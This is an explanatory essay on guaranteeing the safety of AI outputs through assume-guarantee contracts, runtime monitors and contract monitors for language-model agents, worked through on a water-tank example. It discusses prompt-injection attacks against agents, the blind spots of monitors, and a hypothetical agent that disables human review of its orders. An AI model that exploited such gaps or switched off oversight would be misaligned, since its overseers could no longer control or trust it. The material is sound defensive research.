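Lean code is also a program, and compiling it can run instructions that have nothing to do with the proof. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine 13 million lines of AI-generated Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, he put them in a sandbox first, because such code could in theory delete his files. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the checkers of that proof worked on an inert export, which kept them away from any malicious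 code in the original files. Their approval of the proof therefore doesn't show that the original files are safe to run.

The check also does not show whether anyone understands the proof. Alpöge said he was publishing it before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. Mathematicians disagree about the value of a proof that a computer has checked but no person has read in full, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. On 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

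A written explanation may not match the proof that the computer checked. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion, with a written proof and a Lean proof. Hansen argues in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the two don't correspond. If so, the Lean check can still support the theorem, but not the written argument.

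None of this weakens the check of the Riemann hypothesis as a check of an output property. But Claude, which produced the proof, was much less confined than the agent Dalrymple and colleagues described. That agent deals only with a theorem prover, knows only mathematics and computer science, and never learns to communicate with people for any other purpose. Claude is a general-purpose model that talks to people all the time, and checking its proof doesn't show whether its other outputs are safe.

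### Releasing outputs in stages

Staged release replaces some of the modelling with observation. Operators let an output affect a few people or run for a short time, look at what happened, and decide whether to go further. The controller that reads the tank every four steps is a simple example. It works because four steps can't do harm if the pumping is right, and because the next reading shows everything the controller needs.

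Many outputs don't meet these conditions. Nobody can recall a dangerous design after publishing it, and a material may take years to crack. Other harms appear only at scale. Tomašev and colleagues mention the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices. They also note that how well a sandbox economy can be insulated depends on its share of all economic activity. A trial in which agents make 1% of all trades may therefore show little about what would happen if they made half.

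Tomašev and colleagues expect that high-risk sectors may require agents to be tested in an impermeable sandbox before they have contact with the real economy. A sandbox for testing economic advice would have to simulate the people who respond to that advice. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes simulated economies in which policymakers could test a tax reform and see how households, firms and banks adapt. This could reveal a bad policy before it takes effect. But the simulated households respond as their designers or training data lead them to, so a policy that passes may still fail if real households avoid the tax in a way the simulated ones never tried.

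## Assume-guarantee contracts for outputs

An *assume-guarantee contract* states a promise and the conditions it depends on, such as how real households must respond for a simulated tax reform to work in practice. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) describes these contracts as specifications of what a component needs from its environment and what it must do in return. They help companies combine parts from many manufacturers. For a sandbox, the component is the output that leaves it, and the environment is wherever people use that output.

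### Definitions

A contract $C=(V,A,G)$ has three parts. $V$ lists the variables, such as the tank's level, the users' draws and the rain. A run gives each variable a value at every step. $A$ is the set of runs that meet the assumptions, and $G$ is the set of runs that meet the guarantee. If $M$ is the set of runs that a component allows and $E$ the set that an environment allows, then

$$M \text{ satisfies } C \text{ if } M\cap A\subseteq G, \qquad E \text{ is valid for } C \text{ if } E\subseteq A.$$

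*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) is the standard reference, and *Reasoning with Deep Contracts* (Nuzzo, 2024) summarises the main formulas. The formulas are simplest if we first replace $G$ with $\neg A\cup G$, the set of runs that break the assumptions or meet the guarantee. This *saturated* form has the same valid environments as the original, and the same components satisfy it.

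| Relation or operation | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement, $C_1\preceq C_2$ | $A_1\supseteq A_2$ and $G_1\subseteq G_2$ | $C_1$ assumes less and promises more, so it can replace $C_2$ |
| Compatibility | $A\neq\emptyset$ | At least one run meets the assumptions |
| Consistency | $G\neq\emptyset$ | At least one run keeps the promise |
| Conjunction, $C_1\wedge C_2$ | $A=A_1\cup A_2$, $\;G=G_1\cap G_2$ | One component has to satisfy both contracts |
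| Composition, $C_1\otimes C_2$ | $A=(A_1\cap A_2)\cup\neg G_1\cup\neg G_2$, $\;G=G_1\cap G_2$ | Two components work together |

Conjunction is useful when different specialists write requirements for the same part. *Un modele generique de contrat* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) presents an early version of the theory, designed to combine functional and non-functional requirements.

The test for consistency is weak. For example, a contract might accept any demand and guarantee that the tank never runs dry. It passes the test because users draw very little in some runs, but no controller can meet the guarantee if they draw 10 units at once. Phan-Minh's Caltech thesis, *Contract-based Design* (2021), uses a stricter test for one class of contracts, calling a contract *realizable* if the system has a strategy that satisfies it whatever the environment does.

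### A contract for the tank

An engineer turns a sandbox proof into a contract by rewriting each closed-world condition as an assumption about where the output will be used. It also helps to record who can make each assumption true.

| Condition in the sandbox | Assumption about the real waterworks | Who can make it true |
|---|---|---|
| All states listed | The tank starts between 3 and 6, and the pump and sensor work as in the model | The maintenance crew |
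| All actions listed | The controller can operate only the pump's switch | Whoever installs the controller |
| No unlisted outside influence | Users draw 0 to 2 units per step, and at most 3 units of other water ever come in | The water company, and whoever keeps rain out of the tank |
| No unlisted channel out | Nobody else depends on the well that feeds the pump | Nobody so far |

Under the first three assumptions, the original controller, which pumps when the level is 4 or lower, guarantees that the level stays between 3 and 9. The assumption about the well is needed only if the guarantee must also cover the neighbouring farm.

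For the proof, let $s_n$ be the level after $n$ steps and $R_n$ the total amount of other water that has come in by then. The claim is that

$$3\le s_n\le 6+R_n.$$

This is true at the start, when $R_0=0$. Suppose it is true after $n$ steps, and $r$ units of other water come in during the next step.

- If the level is 3 or 4, the pump adds 2 units, which covers the largest draw, so the level doesn't fall. It rises to at most $4+2+r=6+r$, which is no more than $6+R_{n+1}$.
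- If the level is 5 or higher, the pump is off. The largest draw leaves at least 3 units, and the new level is at most $s_n+r\le 6+R_n+r=6+R_{n+1}$.

Since $R_n$ never exceeds 3, the level never exceeds 9.

A waterworks that needs a level between 1 and 9 and expects at most 2 units of inflow from other sources can also use this controller. The tank's contract refines the one the waterworks needs, because it allows more inflow and guarantees a narrower range.

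Three units in total isn't much rain, so the waterworks adds a drain to the roof. When rain starts, the drain's valve takes up to three steps to open, then stays open and diverts all the rain. The drain's contract assumes that at most 1 unit of rain falls per step and that nothing blocks the drain. It guarantees that at most 3 units ever get into the tank.

Under the composition formula, any run with ordinary demand, at most 1 unit of rain per step and an unblocked drain satisfies the combined system's assumption. If no more than 3 units enter the tank, the run meets both contracts' assumptions, so it lies in $A_1\cap A_2$. If more than 3 units enter, the drain has broken its guarantee, so the run lies in $\neg G_2$. The combined system therefore needs no separate assumption about the tank's inflow. Engineers say that the drain's guarantee *discharges* the tank's assumption.

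The combined system still depends on the weather and on someone keeping the drain clear. But the operators can check an assumption about rainfall per step against weather records, which is easier than estimating how much water will ever leak through a roof.

### When an assumption is false

The condition $M\cap A\subseteq G$ places no restriction on runs outside $A$. If the users draw 3 units even once, the controller can flood the tank afterwards and still satisfy its contract. Phan-Minh gives the example of a car park with robot valets. If one car gets a flat tyre and breaks the assumption about its valet's performance, the contract allows all the other valets to stop working.

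A component can also satisfy a contract by making its assumption false. Suppose an agent's contract assumes that a person reviews every order and guarantees that no order exceeds the budget. An agent that switches off the review can order anything without breaking the contract. The contract should therefore rely only on assumptions that the agent can't affect, or its guarantee should forbid the agent from interfering with them.

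Phan-Minh addresses void contracts with a *reactive contract*, which also states what the component must guarantee when conditions change. It is a quadruple $(\mathcal A,\mathcal G,\Delta,R)$, where $\mathcal A$ and $\mathcal G$ are sets of assumptions and guarantees, $\Delta$ contains the sequences in which assumptions may change, and $R$ pairs each assumption in such a sequence with a guarantee. The component must switch guarantees as soon as the assumption changes.

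For the tank, one assumption could be normal demand, with draws of 0 to 2 units, and another could be heavy demand, with draws of 3 units. Under normal demand, the controller must keep the level between 3 and 9. Under heavy demand, the tank may run dry, but it must not overflow and the controller must sound an alarm. If $\Delta$ includes a change from normal to heavy demand, the controller must still meet the heavy-demand requirements when a draw of 3 units breaks the normal-demand assumption.

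The controller also has to notice the change. Phan-Minh requires that no two assumptions allow the same first state, so the current observation always shows which one applies. A level sensor might not be enough for the tank, because a draw of 3 units during 1 unit of rain lowers the level by the same amount as an ordinary draw of 2. With a flow meter on the outlet, the controller could tell them apart.

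In a simulation with two robots on three islands, Phan-Minh checked which of seven guarantees the robots could still meet under each of 72 combinations of starting positions and equipment failures. This took about 40 minutes on a laptop and reduced the 72 cases to 9. An algorithm then used the results to find strategies that still work after a given failure. To prepare for the loss of one button that controls a bridge, the robots never visit their home island at the same time, because the failure would then trap them both there.

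Reactive contracts help only with the changes listed in $\Delta$. If conditions change in any other way, the contract again guarantees nothing about the component's behavior.

### Promises that depend on each other

Suppose an overflow would jam the drain's valve. The drain then limits the inflow only if the tank doesn't overflow, and the tank is sure not to overflow only if the drain limits the inflow. Let $I$ be the set of runs with at most 3 units of inflow, and $L$ the set of runs in which the level never exceeds 9. The tank guarantees $L$ if $I$ holds, and the drain guarantees $I$ if $L$ holds.

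These two contracts don't ensure that $I$ and $L$ both hold. A run in which rain pours in and the tank overflows satisfies both contracts, because both assumptions are false. Under the composition formula, their combined assumption simplifies to $I\cup L$, so somebody still has to establish $I$ or $L$ by other means.

The circular argument becomes sound if at least one of the two promises depends only on the other having held at earlier steps. Suppose an overflow affects the valve only from the next step on. If the level has stayed at 9 or below through step $n$, the drain keeps the total inflow within 3 units through step $n+1$, so the tank also keeps its level at 9 or below through step $n+1$. Both promises hold at the start, so by induction they hold at every step.

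This argument works for safety properties, where a broken promise always has a first step at which it fails, but not for promises that something will eventually happen. Suppose a writing agent promises to deliver a draft if it eventually gets comments, and a reviewing agent promises comments if it eventually gets a draft. If both wait forever, both satisfy their contracts. *A Contract Framework for Reasoning about Safety and Progress* (Ben-Hafaiedh, Graf and Quinton, 2010) gives a condition under which engineers can use circular reasoning to check refinement, and applies the method to a network protocol that needs both safety and progress.

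An assumption can also go unchecked because nobody is responsible for it. In the verified system Chapar, for example, nobody had made sure that the network was as reliable as the proof assumed. The whole system can then fail even if each part meets its own specification.

Phan-Minh's thesis on the design of an automated car park shows how much contracts have to cover. The proof that every customer with a working car gets it back uses the number of cars between that car and the exit, which never rises and eventually falls to zero. But a broken-down car could block the way forever, so the contracts also have to guarantee that broken cars eventually get towed. The proof also assumes that pedestrians don't block cars forever, which no part of the software can ensure.

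### Computing what a component needs

Engineers who write assumptions by hand may require more than the component needs. A computer can instead work out the *weakest assumption*, which allows every environment in which the component is safe and no others. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues at NASA, Carnegie Mellon and Boeing, uses the following method.

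1. Add an error state to the system's model, which the model enters whenever it breaks the safety property.
2. Choose which events an observer can see and hide the rest.
3. For each sequence of visible events, work out every state the system could be in. If one of them is the error state, mark the sequence as unsafe.
4. Allow any sequence that the system never produces, since it can't do harm.
5. Remove the unsafe sequences. The remaining ones form the weakest assumption.

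Suppose an observer of the tank sees only how much rain enters, while demand stays between 0 and 2. The highest possible level starts at 6 and rises by 1 with each unit of rain. After 3 units, the highest possible level is 9, and another unit could cause an overflow. The weakest assumption about the rain alone is therefore "at most 3 units in total", as in the tank's contract.

If the observer also sees the draws, the weakest assumption allows much more rain. For example, if 1 unit of rain comes in and users draw 1 unit at every step, a tank that starts at 6 stays there forever. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove this relationship in general: the more events are hidden, the stricter the assumption has to be. <!-- -->

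Their main case is an aeroplane that steers itself along a taxiway. A neural network, TaxiNet, estimates the plane's position from camera images, and a controller steers by these estimates. Nobody can model the network, the camera and all possible lighting precisely enough for a proof. The team therefore leaves them out and calculates which estimates would keep the plane on the taxiway. The argument follows this rule, where $M_1$ is the controller and the plane's motion, $M_2$ the camera and network, and $P$ the safety property:

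$$\frac{\langle A,M_1,P\rangle\qquad\langle \mathit{true},M_2,A\rangle}{\langle \mathit{true},M_1\parallel M_2,P\rangle}$$

If $M_1$ is safe whenever $A$ holds, and $M_2$ always ensures $A$, then the two together are safe. The computation provides a suitable $A$, but the team considers it infeasible to prove that the network always satisfies $A$. They propose using $A$ to monitor the network's estimates at runtime, and to test and train the network.

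The team reports that the assumptions were small and understandable even though the network has many possible outputs. They also used the network's measured error rates to estimate how often the network would violate the assumptions, and therefore how restrictive a monitor would be in practice.

The method can also produce simpler rules for which estimates are acceptable in each real state. Suppose a neural network reads the tank's level from a camera, no rain gets in, and the level has to stay between 1 and 9. As with the guard on the tank, the rule only restricts the network at extreme levels. It must report 4 or lower at levels 1 and 2, and 5 or higher at levels 8 and 9. A network could therefore be wrong most of the time and still keep the level in range.

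A monitor that receives only the readings can't check these rules, because the readings may differ from the real level. If the tank starts between 3 and 6 and the readings can be wrong by any amount, the real level could be anywhere from 1 to 8 after two steps. Running the pump could then cause an overflow, and leaving it off could empty the tank, so no sequence of readings can guarantee a safe third step. This kind of monitor is more useful for systems whose movement depends mostly on their commands.

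### Agents that fail together

An AI agent can rarely guarantee that it will succeed. Nuzzo argues that existing contract frameworks don't capture uncertainty well, which often leads to overly cautious designs, and proposes *stochastic contracts* that attach probabilities to promises. Suppose the drain limits the inflow with 99% probability, and the tank's equipment works as assumed with 99.9% probability. The chance that at least one fails is at most 1.1%, so the level stays between 3 and 9 with at least 98.9% probability, provided the other assumptions hold.

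*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) applies probabilistic contracts to language-model agents. Each contract has preconditions, rules that the agent must never break, and softer rules that it may break if it recovers within a set number of steps. When agent $A$ passes work to agent $B$, $A$'s output must have the right form and meet $B$'s preconditions. $A$ also must not have permission to do anything that $B$'s policy prohibits, and any recovery by $A$ must leave $B$'s preconditions intact.

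If $A$, $B$ and the handoff between them succeed with probabilities of at least $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_h$, an earlier version of the framework gives the bound

$$p_{A\oplus B}\ge p_A\,p_B\,p_h.$$

This also assumes that, once the handoff is sound, $A$'s success does not change $B$'s chance of success. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on 18,000 simulated retail and financial tasks and scored the results with ordinary code. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, while the second agent's model varied. The odds ratio in the table is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has not. A value of 1 means no association.

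| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, measured | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 784 |
| Different model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 131 |
| Different model, different company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 107 |

With two copies of the same model, both failed in 90% of the tasks where at least one did. Using two different models significantly weakened the association between their failures, but choosing them from different companies had no consistent further effect.

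Besides sharing weaknesses, the agents may fail together because the second worked with the first one's output and could receive a mistake from it. In a smaller test, Mistral Small failed 5.9% of the time when it followed Grok 4.5, compared with 37.2% when it followed another copy of itself. This suggests that much of the shared failure came from bad input. But the agents' failures were also associated in arrangements where they never saw each other's work. Some tasks may also be too hard for all of these models.

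Whether the independence assumption is dangerous depends on how people combine the agents. If both have to succeed, the table's failure rates for two copies of one model would give a 38% chance of success under independence, while the measured rate was 60%. The bound is then too pessimistic. If one success is enough, as when a reviewer should catch a writer's mistakes, independence predicts that both fail in about 15% of tasks, but they actually did in 36%. For failures $F_1$ and $F_2$, each equal to 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise,

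$$\Pr(F_1=F_2=1)=\Pr(F_1=1)\Pr(F_2=1)+\mathrm{Cov}(F_1,F_2),$$

so a positive covariance makes a backup less useful than it seems.

There is also a bound that needs no assumption about dependence. If $m$ agents succeed with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_m$, then

$$\max\Big(0,\;\sum_{i=1}^m p_i-(m-1)\Big)\le\Pr(\text{all succeed})\le\min_i p_i.$$

If four agents each succeed 75% of the time, the lower bound is zero, which is useless. If they each succeed 99% of the time, the bound is 96%, almost the same as the 96.1% that independence would give. The independence assumption therefore matters most for unreliable agents.

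Fitting a statistical model of the dependence can make matters worse. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed a case with three agents in which a standard model matched every individual and pairwise success rate but estimated the chance that all three succeed at 39.2% instead of the true 33.0%. A lower limit that should have been correct 95% of the time was correct in 36% of simulations with 250 tasks and in only 1% with 2,000, because more data made the estimate more precise without correcting its error.

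Their alternative calculates the lowest chance that all the agents succeed under any pattern of dependence that fits the measured success rates, allowing for sampling error. For four agents and 717 tasks, this lower limit was 24.6% using individual and pairwise rates, and 41.2% after they added the rates for groups of three. All four agents actually succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks. Because the four had worked on the same tasks, counting those shared successes directly would have given a lower limit of about 50%. The more complicated method is useful when nobody has run the whole combination together.

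These limits are themselves contracts. They assume that the tasks are independent and come from the same mix as the tested ones, and that the models and their arrangement have not changed. If an operator replaces a model, the old limit no longer applies, even if the new model is better.

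## Checking the contract's assumptions after release

Somebody has to notice when one of a contract's assumptions stops being true. In the sandbox, engineers can prove that a controller meets its guarantee whenever the assumptions hold. They can't prove the assumptions there, because these describe the place where the controller will later be used, which could be a tank with a sealed roof or one with an open hatch.

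A *runtime monitor*, a program that watches a deployed system and reports when a stated condition fails, helps to fill this gap. Unlike an exhaustive check, which covers every run the model allows, a monitor covers only the current run. But it checks the real system and usually needs little computing power. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) combines a proof with a monitor for a simulated Mars rover. The proof covers the link between the rover's decision-making program and its surroundings, and the monitor checks during each run whether the surroundings meet the proof's assumptions.

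Engineers have to check the monitor too. If the sensor reports litres and a software library converts them to units for the controller, a monitor that mistakes the litres for units will raise a false alarm.

### A test derived from the proof

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the monitor from the model that engineers have already proved safe. For each pair of successive observations, the monitor asks whether the model could have gone from the first to the second in one step. For the tank, with old level $s$, new level $s'$ and $a$ units from the pump, the question is whether some permitted draw $e$ explains the change:

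$$\exists e\in\{0,1,2\}:\quad s'=\min(10,\max(0,s+a-e)).$$

Searching for an explanation while the system runs could take too long, so a theorem prover simplifies the question beforehand until only arithmetic is left. For the original controller, which pumps at level 4 or lower, this gives

$$\begin{cases} s\le s'\le s+2 & \text{if } s\le 4,\\ s-2\le s'\le s & \text{if } s\ge 5.\end{cases}$$

In an example from *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), a quantity $x$ can only grow, so the test only checks that $x^+\ge x$, where $x^+$ is the new value. It raises an alarm whenever $x$ falls.

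*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of safety rules for self-driving cars, explains why passing the test extends the proof to the real system. The proof has the form $A\rightarrow[\alpha]P$, which means that from any state satisfying $A$, the model $\alpha$ can reach only states satisfying $P$. Passing the test means that the model can go from the old observed state to the new one, so if the old state satisfies $A$, the new one must satisfy $P$. For the tank, both conditions can be "the level is between 3 and 6", so the argument repeats at every step. As long as the tank starts in that range and every step passes, the real levels form a run of the model, and the proof guarantees that they stay in the range.

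The monitor can also test decisions before they take effect. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a monitor that sits between the controller and the equipment. If a learned controller tries to turn the pump on at level 8, which the proved rule never does, the monitor can block the command. Rain shows up only in the next reading, so the monitor can't block its effects in advance.

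### Rain in the monitored tank

The tank is at level 6, nobody draws water, and 1 unit of rain comes in per step. The pump is off, so in the model the level can only stay the same or fall. The monitor raises an alarm when the level reaches 7, three steps before it reaches 10.

If users draw 1 unit while 1 unit of rain comes in, the level stays at 6 and the monitor raises no alarm. This does no harm, because the model also allows the level to stay at 6, which happens when nobody draws water and no rain falls. The proof depends only on the levels, whatever causes them. If demand later stops and the rain continues, the level rises to 7 and the monitor raises the alarm with the same three steps left.

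Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives a general condition for when a monitor's observations are enough. Let $\tau$ and $\tau'$ be two possible histories, $obs$ what the monitor sees of them, and $b$ the correct answer to the question it has to decide. A monitor can always answer correctly if and only if

$$obs(\tau)=obs(\tau')\;\Rightarrow\; b(\tau)=b(\tau').$$

Level readings meet this condition for the question "Has the level stayed between 3 and 6?" but not for "Have users ever drawn more than 2 units?", because rain can hide a large draw.

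Inaccurate readings delay the alarm. Suppose the sensor can be off by 1 unit in either direction. A monitor that allows for this error but compares only two successive readings would never raise an alarm in the same rain, because a rise of 1 could always be a sensor error. A monitor that tracks every level consistent with all the readings would raise one. After readings of 6 and 7, the only level that fits is 6. The next reading, 8, would require a level of at least 7, which the model doesn't allow, so the alarm comes at level 8 instead of 7.

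The choice of condition affects the timing even more. The tank's contract allows up to 3 units of other water in total, so nothing has broken the contract when the level reaches 7. A monitor that raised an alarm only after counting more than 3 extra units would do so just as the tank reached 10. The contract's assumption is as weak as its guarantee permits, so a violation may leave no time to respond. A stricter condition gives an earlier warning but also more unnecessary alarms. If the rain stops at level 7, for example, the original rule keeps the tank safe without any help, since the range from 1 to 9 is also an invariant.

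### Fallback controllers and the time to respond

One response to an alarm is to switch controllers. In the Simplex design, from the 1990s, a capable but unverified controller runs the system as long as its decisions pass a monitor's safety checks. Otherwise, a simple verified controller takes over. For example, a language-model agent could run the pump when electricity is cheap, with the original rule as the fallback. Mitsch and Platzer (2014) introduced ModelPlex as "Simplex for Hybrid System Models". ModelPlex adds a proof that the monitor is correct, and the monitor checks the physical world as well as the controller.

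The fallback has to work under the conditions that caused the alarm. When the alarm comes at level 7 because of rain, switching to the original rule achieves nothing, because the pump is already off. The waterworks needs a drain, and the drain has to open in time. In general,

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{respond}}<t_{\text{harm}},$$

where $t_{\text{detect}}$ is the time from the broken assumption to the alarm, $t_{\text{respond}}$ the time from the alarm until the response works, and $t_{\text{harm}}$ the time from the broken assumption to the harm.

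The roof drain in the tank's contract takes up to three steps to open. This is fast enough if the valve starts to move when the rain starts, because at most 3 units get in. But if the valve waits for the monitor, 1 unit is already in the tank and 3 more can follow, which raises the level from 6 to 10. The condition fails because detection takes one step and the response takes three, for a total of four, and the harm also takes four. A valve that opened in two steps would be fast enough. With the less accurate sensor, it would have to open in one step.

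Delayed information can break the condition in software too. A monitor relying on the smart-home software that Zhan and colleagues tested would sometimes have been minutes late in detecting that somebody had switched on a television.

Some actions leave no time to correct a mistake. An agent can't undo emailing a passport scan to the wrong office, deleting a file without a backup, publishing a design or releasing a chemical into a river. The check has to come before such actions, because an alarm afterwards can only limit further damage. Operators can sometimes create time by delaying an action's effect. If the email program holds every message for ten minutes, or the storage system keeps deleted files for 30 days, a monitor has that long to find the mistake.

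### Weakened guarantees

A system can sometimes keep running with a weaker guarantee when an assumption fails. Phan-Minh's reactive contracts list a separate guarantee for each change that engineers expect. *Contract-Driven Runtime Adaptation* (Kang, Ganlath and colleagues, 2024) instead weakens the guarantee according to how badly the assumption is violated. Its *adaptive contract* $(A,G,\omega)$ adds a weakening operator $\omega$ to the assumption and guarantee. If the environment breaks the assumption by at most $d_A$, the component may fall short of its guarantee by at most $\omega(d_A)$. An ordinary contract corresponds to $\omega=\infty$, since it guarantees nothing once its assumption fails.

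A tank contract could assume at most 2 units of rain in total and guarantee a level of at most 8. Since the level never exceeds 6 plus the total rain, each extra unit of rain raises the bound on the level by 1, so $\omega(d)=d$. The tank is still safe with 1 extra unit, but not with 2.

Kang and colleagues' main example is a car that follows another at a set distance. Its contract assumes that data about the car in front arrives within 100 milliseconds. The contract guarantees at least 3 seconds to a collision and a gap that keeps returning to 20 metres or less. If the delay grows to 500 milliseconds, a solver looks for the smallest concession that still guarantees the 3 seconds. In the paper's example, it increases the gap to 22 metres.

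They tested a similar contract in a driving simulator with four different delays, once with adaptation and once without. Without adaptation, the car hit the one in front in one test and nearly hit it in another, but it avoided both with adaptation. The solver took about 80 milliseconds on average, during which a car at 35 metres per second (the speed set for the car in front) travels 2.8 metres.

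With longer delays, however, the solver more often failed to find a solution, and the car then went back to its original gap. This made the protection least reliable at long delays, when it was most needed. A longer default gap would have been a better fallback. Eight simulated runs are also too few to show how often the method works.

### How confident is the monitor?

Many assumptions concern things that no sensor measures exactly. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose giving each assumption a probability as well as a verdict of true or false. Their example is an underwater vehicle that uses sonar to follow a pipeline and avoid obstacles. The proof about the vehicle depends on six assumptions, but not all of them matter all the time.

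| Assumption | When it matters |
|---|---|
| The vehicle is in a state that the proof covers | Always |
| The vehicle moves as the model predicts | Always |
| The estimated distance and direction of the pipeline are accurate enough | Always |
| The estimated distance to an obstacle is accurate enough | When the vehicle detects an obstacle |
| The vehicle never detects an obstacle that isn't there | When the vehicle detects an obstacle |
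| The vehicle never misses an obstacle | When the vehicle detects no obstacle |

(This follows the paper's explanation. Its printed formula swaps the last two.)

The proof guarantees safety if the relevant assumptions hold, and the vehicle may be safe even if they don't. The probability that they all hold is therefore a lower limit on the probability that the vehicle is safe. Leaving out irrelevant assumptions raises this limit and prevents needless alarms.

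Combining the probabilities is harder. Murky water can make the vehicle both miss an obstacle and misjudge a distance, so multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent can give the wrong result, as it did for agents that fail together. A lower limit that allows for any dependence avoids this error, but with dozens of assumptions it can become too low to be useful.

The probabilities must also be accurate, which is hard to check because nobody observes the vehicle's true distance from an obstacle during a mission. The paper is a position paper and reports no tests of the complete method.

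### Contract monitors for language-model agents

In 2026, several groups applied contracts to the actions of language-model agents. Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock requires the agent to prove that each action is acceptable, whereas these monitors do the checking themselves.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that checks an agent's actions against rules written in temporal logic, which can express "before", "after" and "always". One rule might require an approval before any refund and limit each refund to 42 dollars. ContrAgent turns each rule into a small program that checks every tool call (a request to use an outside program or service) before the call runs. If the agent proposes a refund of 50 dollars, ContrAgent blocks it and tells the agent why. ContrAgent keeps assumptions about the environment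 separate from promises by the agent, so a report shows which of them failed.

The method assumes that the software running the agent reports every event accurately and that the rules are correct. For the tests, a language model drafted the rules and people reviewed them. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for safety properties whose assumptions hold, checking a run step by step finds a violation if and only if checking the finished record does. Their faster implementation never reports a violation that doesn't exist, but it may report a real one later than is theoretically possible.

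They tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven areas, such as banking and healthcare, with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | None |
| The rules in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 seconds |
| A second language model that judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 seconds |
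| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 seconds |

With a weaker model, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, while the rules in the prompt blocked only 45%. ContrAgent's verdict depends on the proposed call, not on how well the agent follows instructions. The weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks, though, at 68%.

Xiao and colleagues also replayed old records from 23 models. ContrAgent wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe runs for 19 of the models, and 4.5% in the worst case. But it caught only about 75% of the unsafe runs. They attribute the misses to rules missing from the library. This suggests that the 98% in the live tests may not generalize as well as it seemed to.

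In another test, ContrAgent replayed attacks in which text in emails or search results tries to redirect the agent. The attacks' success rate fell from 18.0% to 5.3%, with 0.8% false alarms and a delay of 0.16 milliseconds per call. The rules used the benchmark's information about which recipients were legitimate. A real operator would have to supply that information. Two of the three researchers belong to Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent builds on.

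**Limits on effects.** *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) covers agents that look for security flaws in a client's websites. These agents need abilities that would be harmful if used on anyone else's website. In the paper's example, the agent may contact only the client's sites, make at most 10,000 requests, use only two kinds of request, both of which normally just read data, and send reports only to the operator's dashboard.

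The monitor lets an effect through only if the target is in scope, the contract allows this kind of effect and doesn't forbid it, the budget is large enough, and any declared flow of data goes to an approved place. If a permitted page redirects the agent to another company's site, the monitor blocks the next request.

The guarantee rests on an *effect observability assumption*. Every network request, file access or program start has to appear correctly as an event, and the monitor has to receive it before it takes effect. If $\mathrm{Run}_C(P)$ is what remains of a sequence $P$ of proposed effects after the monitor has removed the inadmissible ones, the theorem is

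$$\mathrm{Run}_C(P)\models C\quad\text{for every finite } P,$$

which means that what remains always satisfies the contract $C$. The proof is by induction. The empty record satisfies the contract, a blocked effect leaves the record unchanged, and the monitor adds an effect only if the longer record still satisfies the contract. Nothing in the proof depends on how the agent behaves.

Lean has checked the core theorems, but it can't check whether a real installation detects every effect. The theorem also doesn't cover the contents of permitted messages, the agent's intentions or whether the agent ever finishes its work. David and colleagues report no effectiveness tests or delay measurements, but they show that if the monitor keeps running totals, the work per event grows only with the number of budgets and declared data flows.

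**Records of whole runs.** *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) records every message, tool call and use of memory in systems with several agents. Some contracts apply to single steps and others to the whole record. The framework can allow, rewrite or block an action, and the record shows which step first broke a contract.

One of the framework's checks looks for stalled agents. It adds up the unfinished subtasks, pending approvals and active retries, and reports a problem if the total hasn't fallen at any point over a set number of steps. Like a deadline, this turns "the work eventually finishes" into a condition that a monitor can check. The check would also flag agents that are only waiting for a slow human approval. The framework assumes that the record contains the relevant events, and some checks may depend on another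 language model's judgement. The paper offers definitions and ways of measuring rather than a proof of safety. It reports no full empirical study, so the framework's false alarm rate and overhead are unknown.

Ferrando's AgenticRV system combines monitors that use different methods. In his example, an agent responds to computer failures. One monitor uses temporal logic to check that a repair follows a recent approval and a recent backup. The other is an ordinary program that checks where the agent sends its report and whether the text contains a secret.

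Ferrando proves that such a system prevents every unsafe effect under four conditions.

1. Every effect passes through a point where the system can stop it.
2. The system checks and carries out effects one at a time.
3. A mandatory monitor rejects every unsafe effect before it happens.
4. A rejection or a failure of the monitor actually stops the effect.

The second condition matters when two agents share a budget of 100 euros. If each asks to spend 80 and the monitor checks both requests before recording either payment, both pass. The third condition rules out late verdicts, which can lead to a repair but can't prevent the effect.

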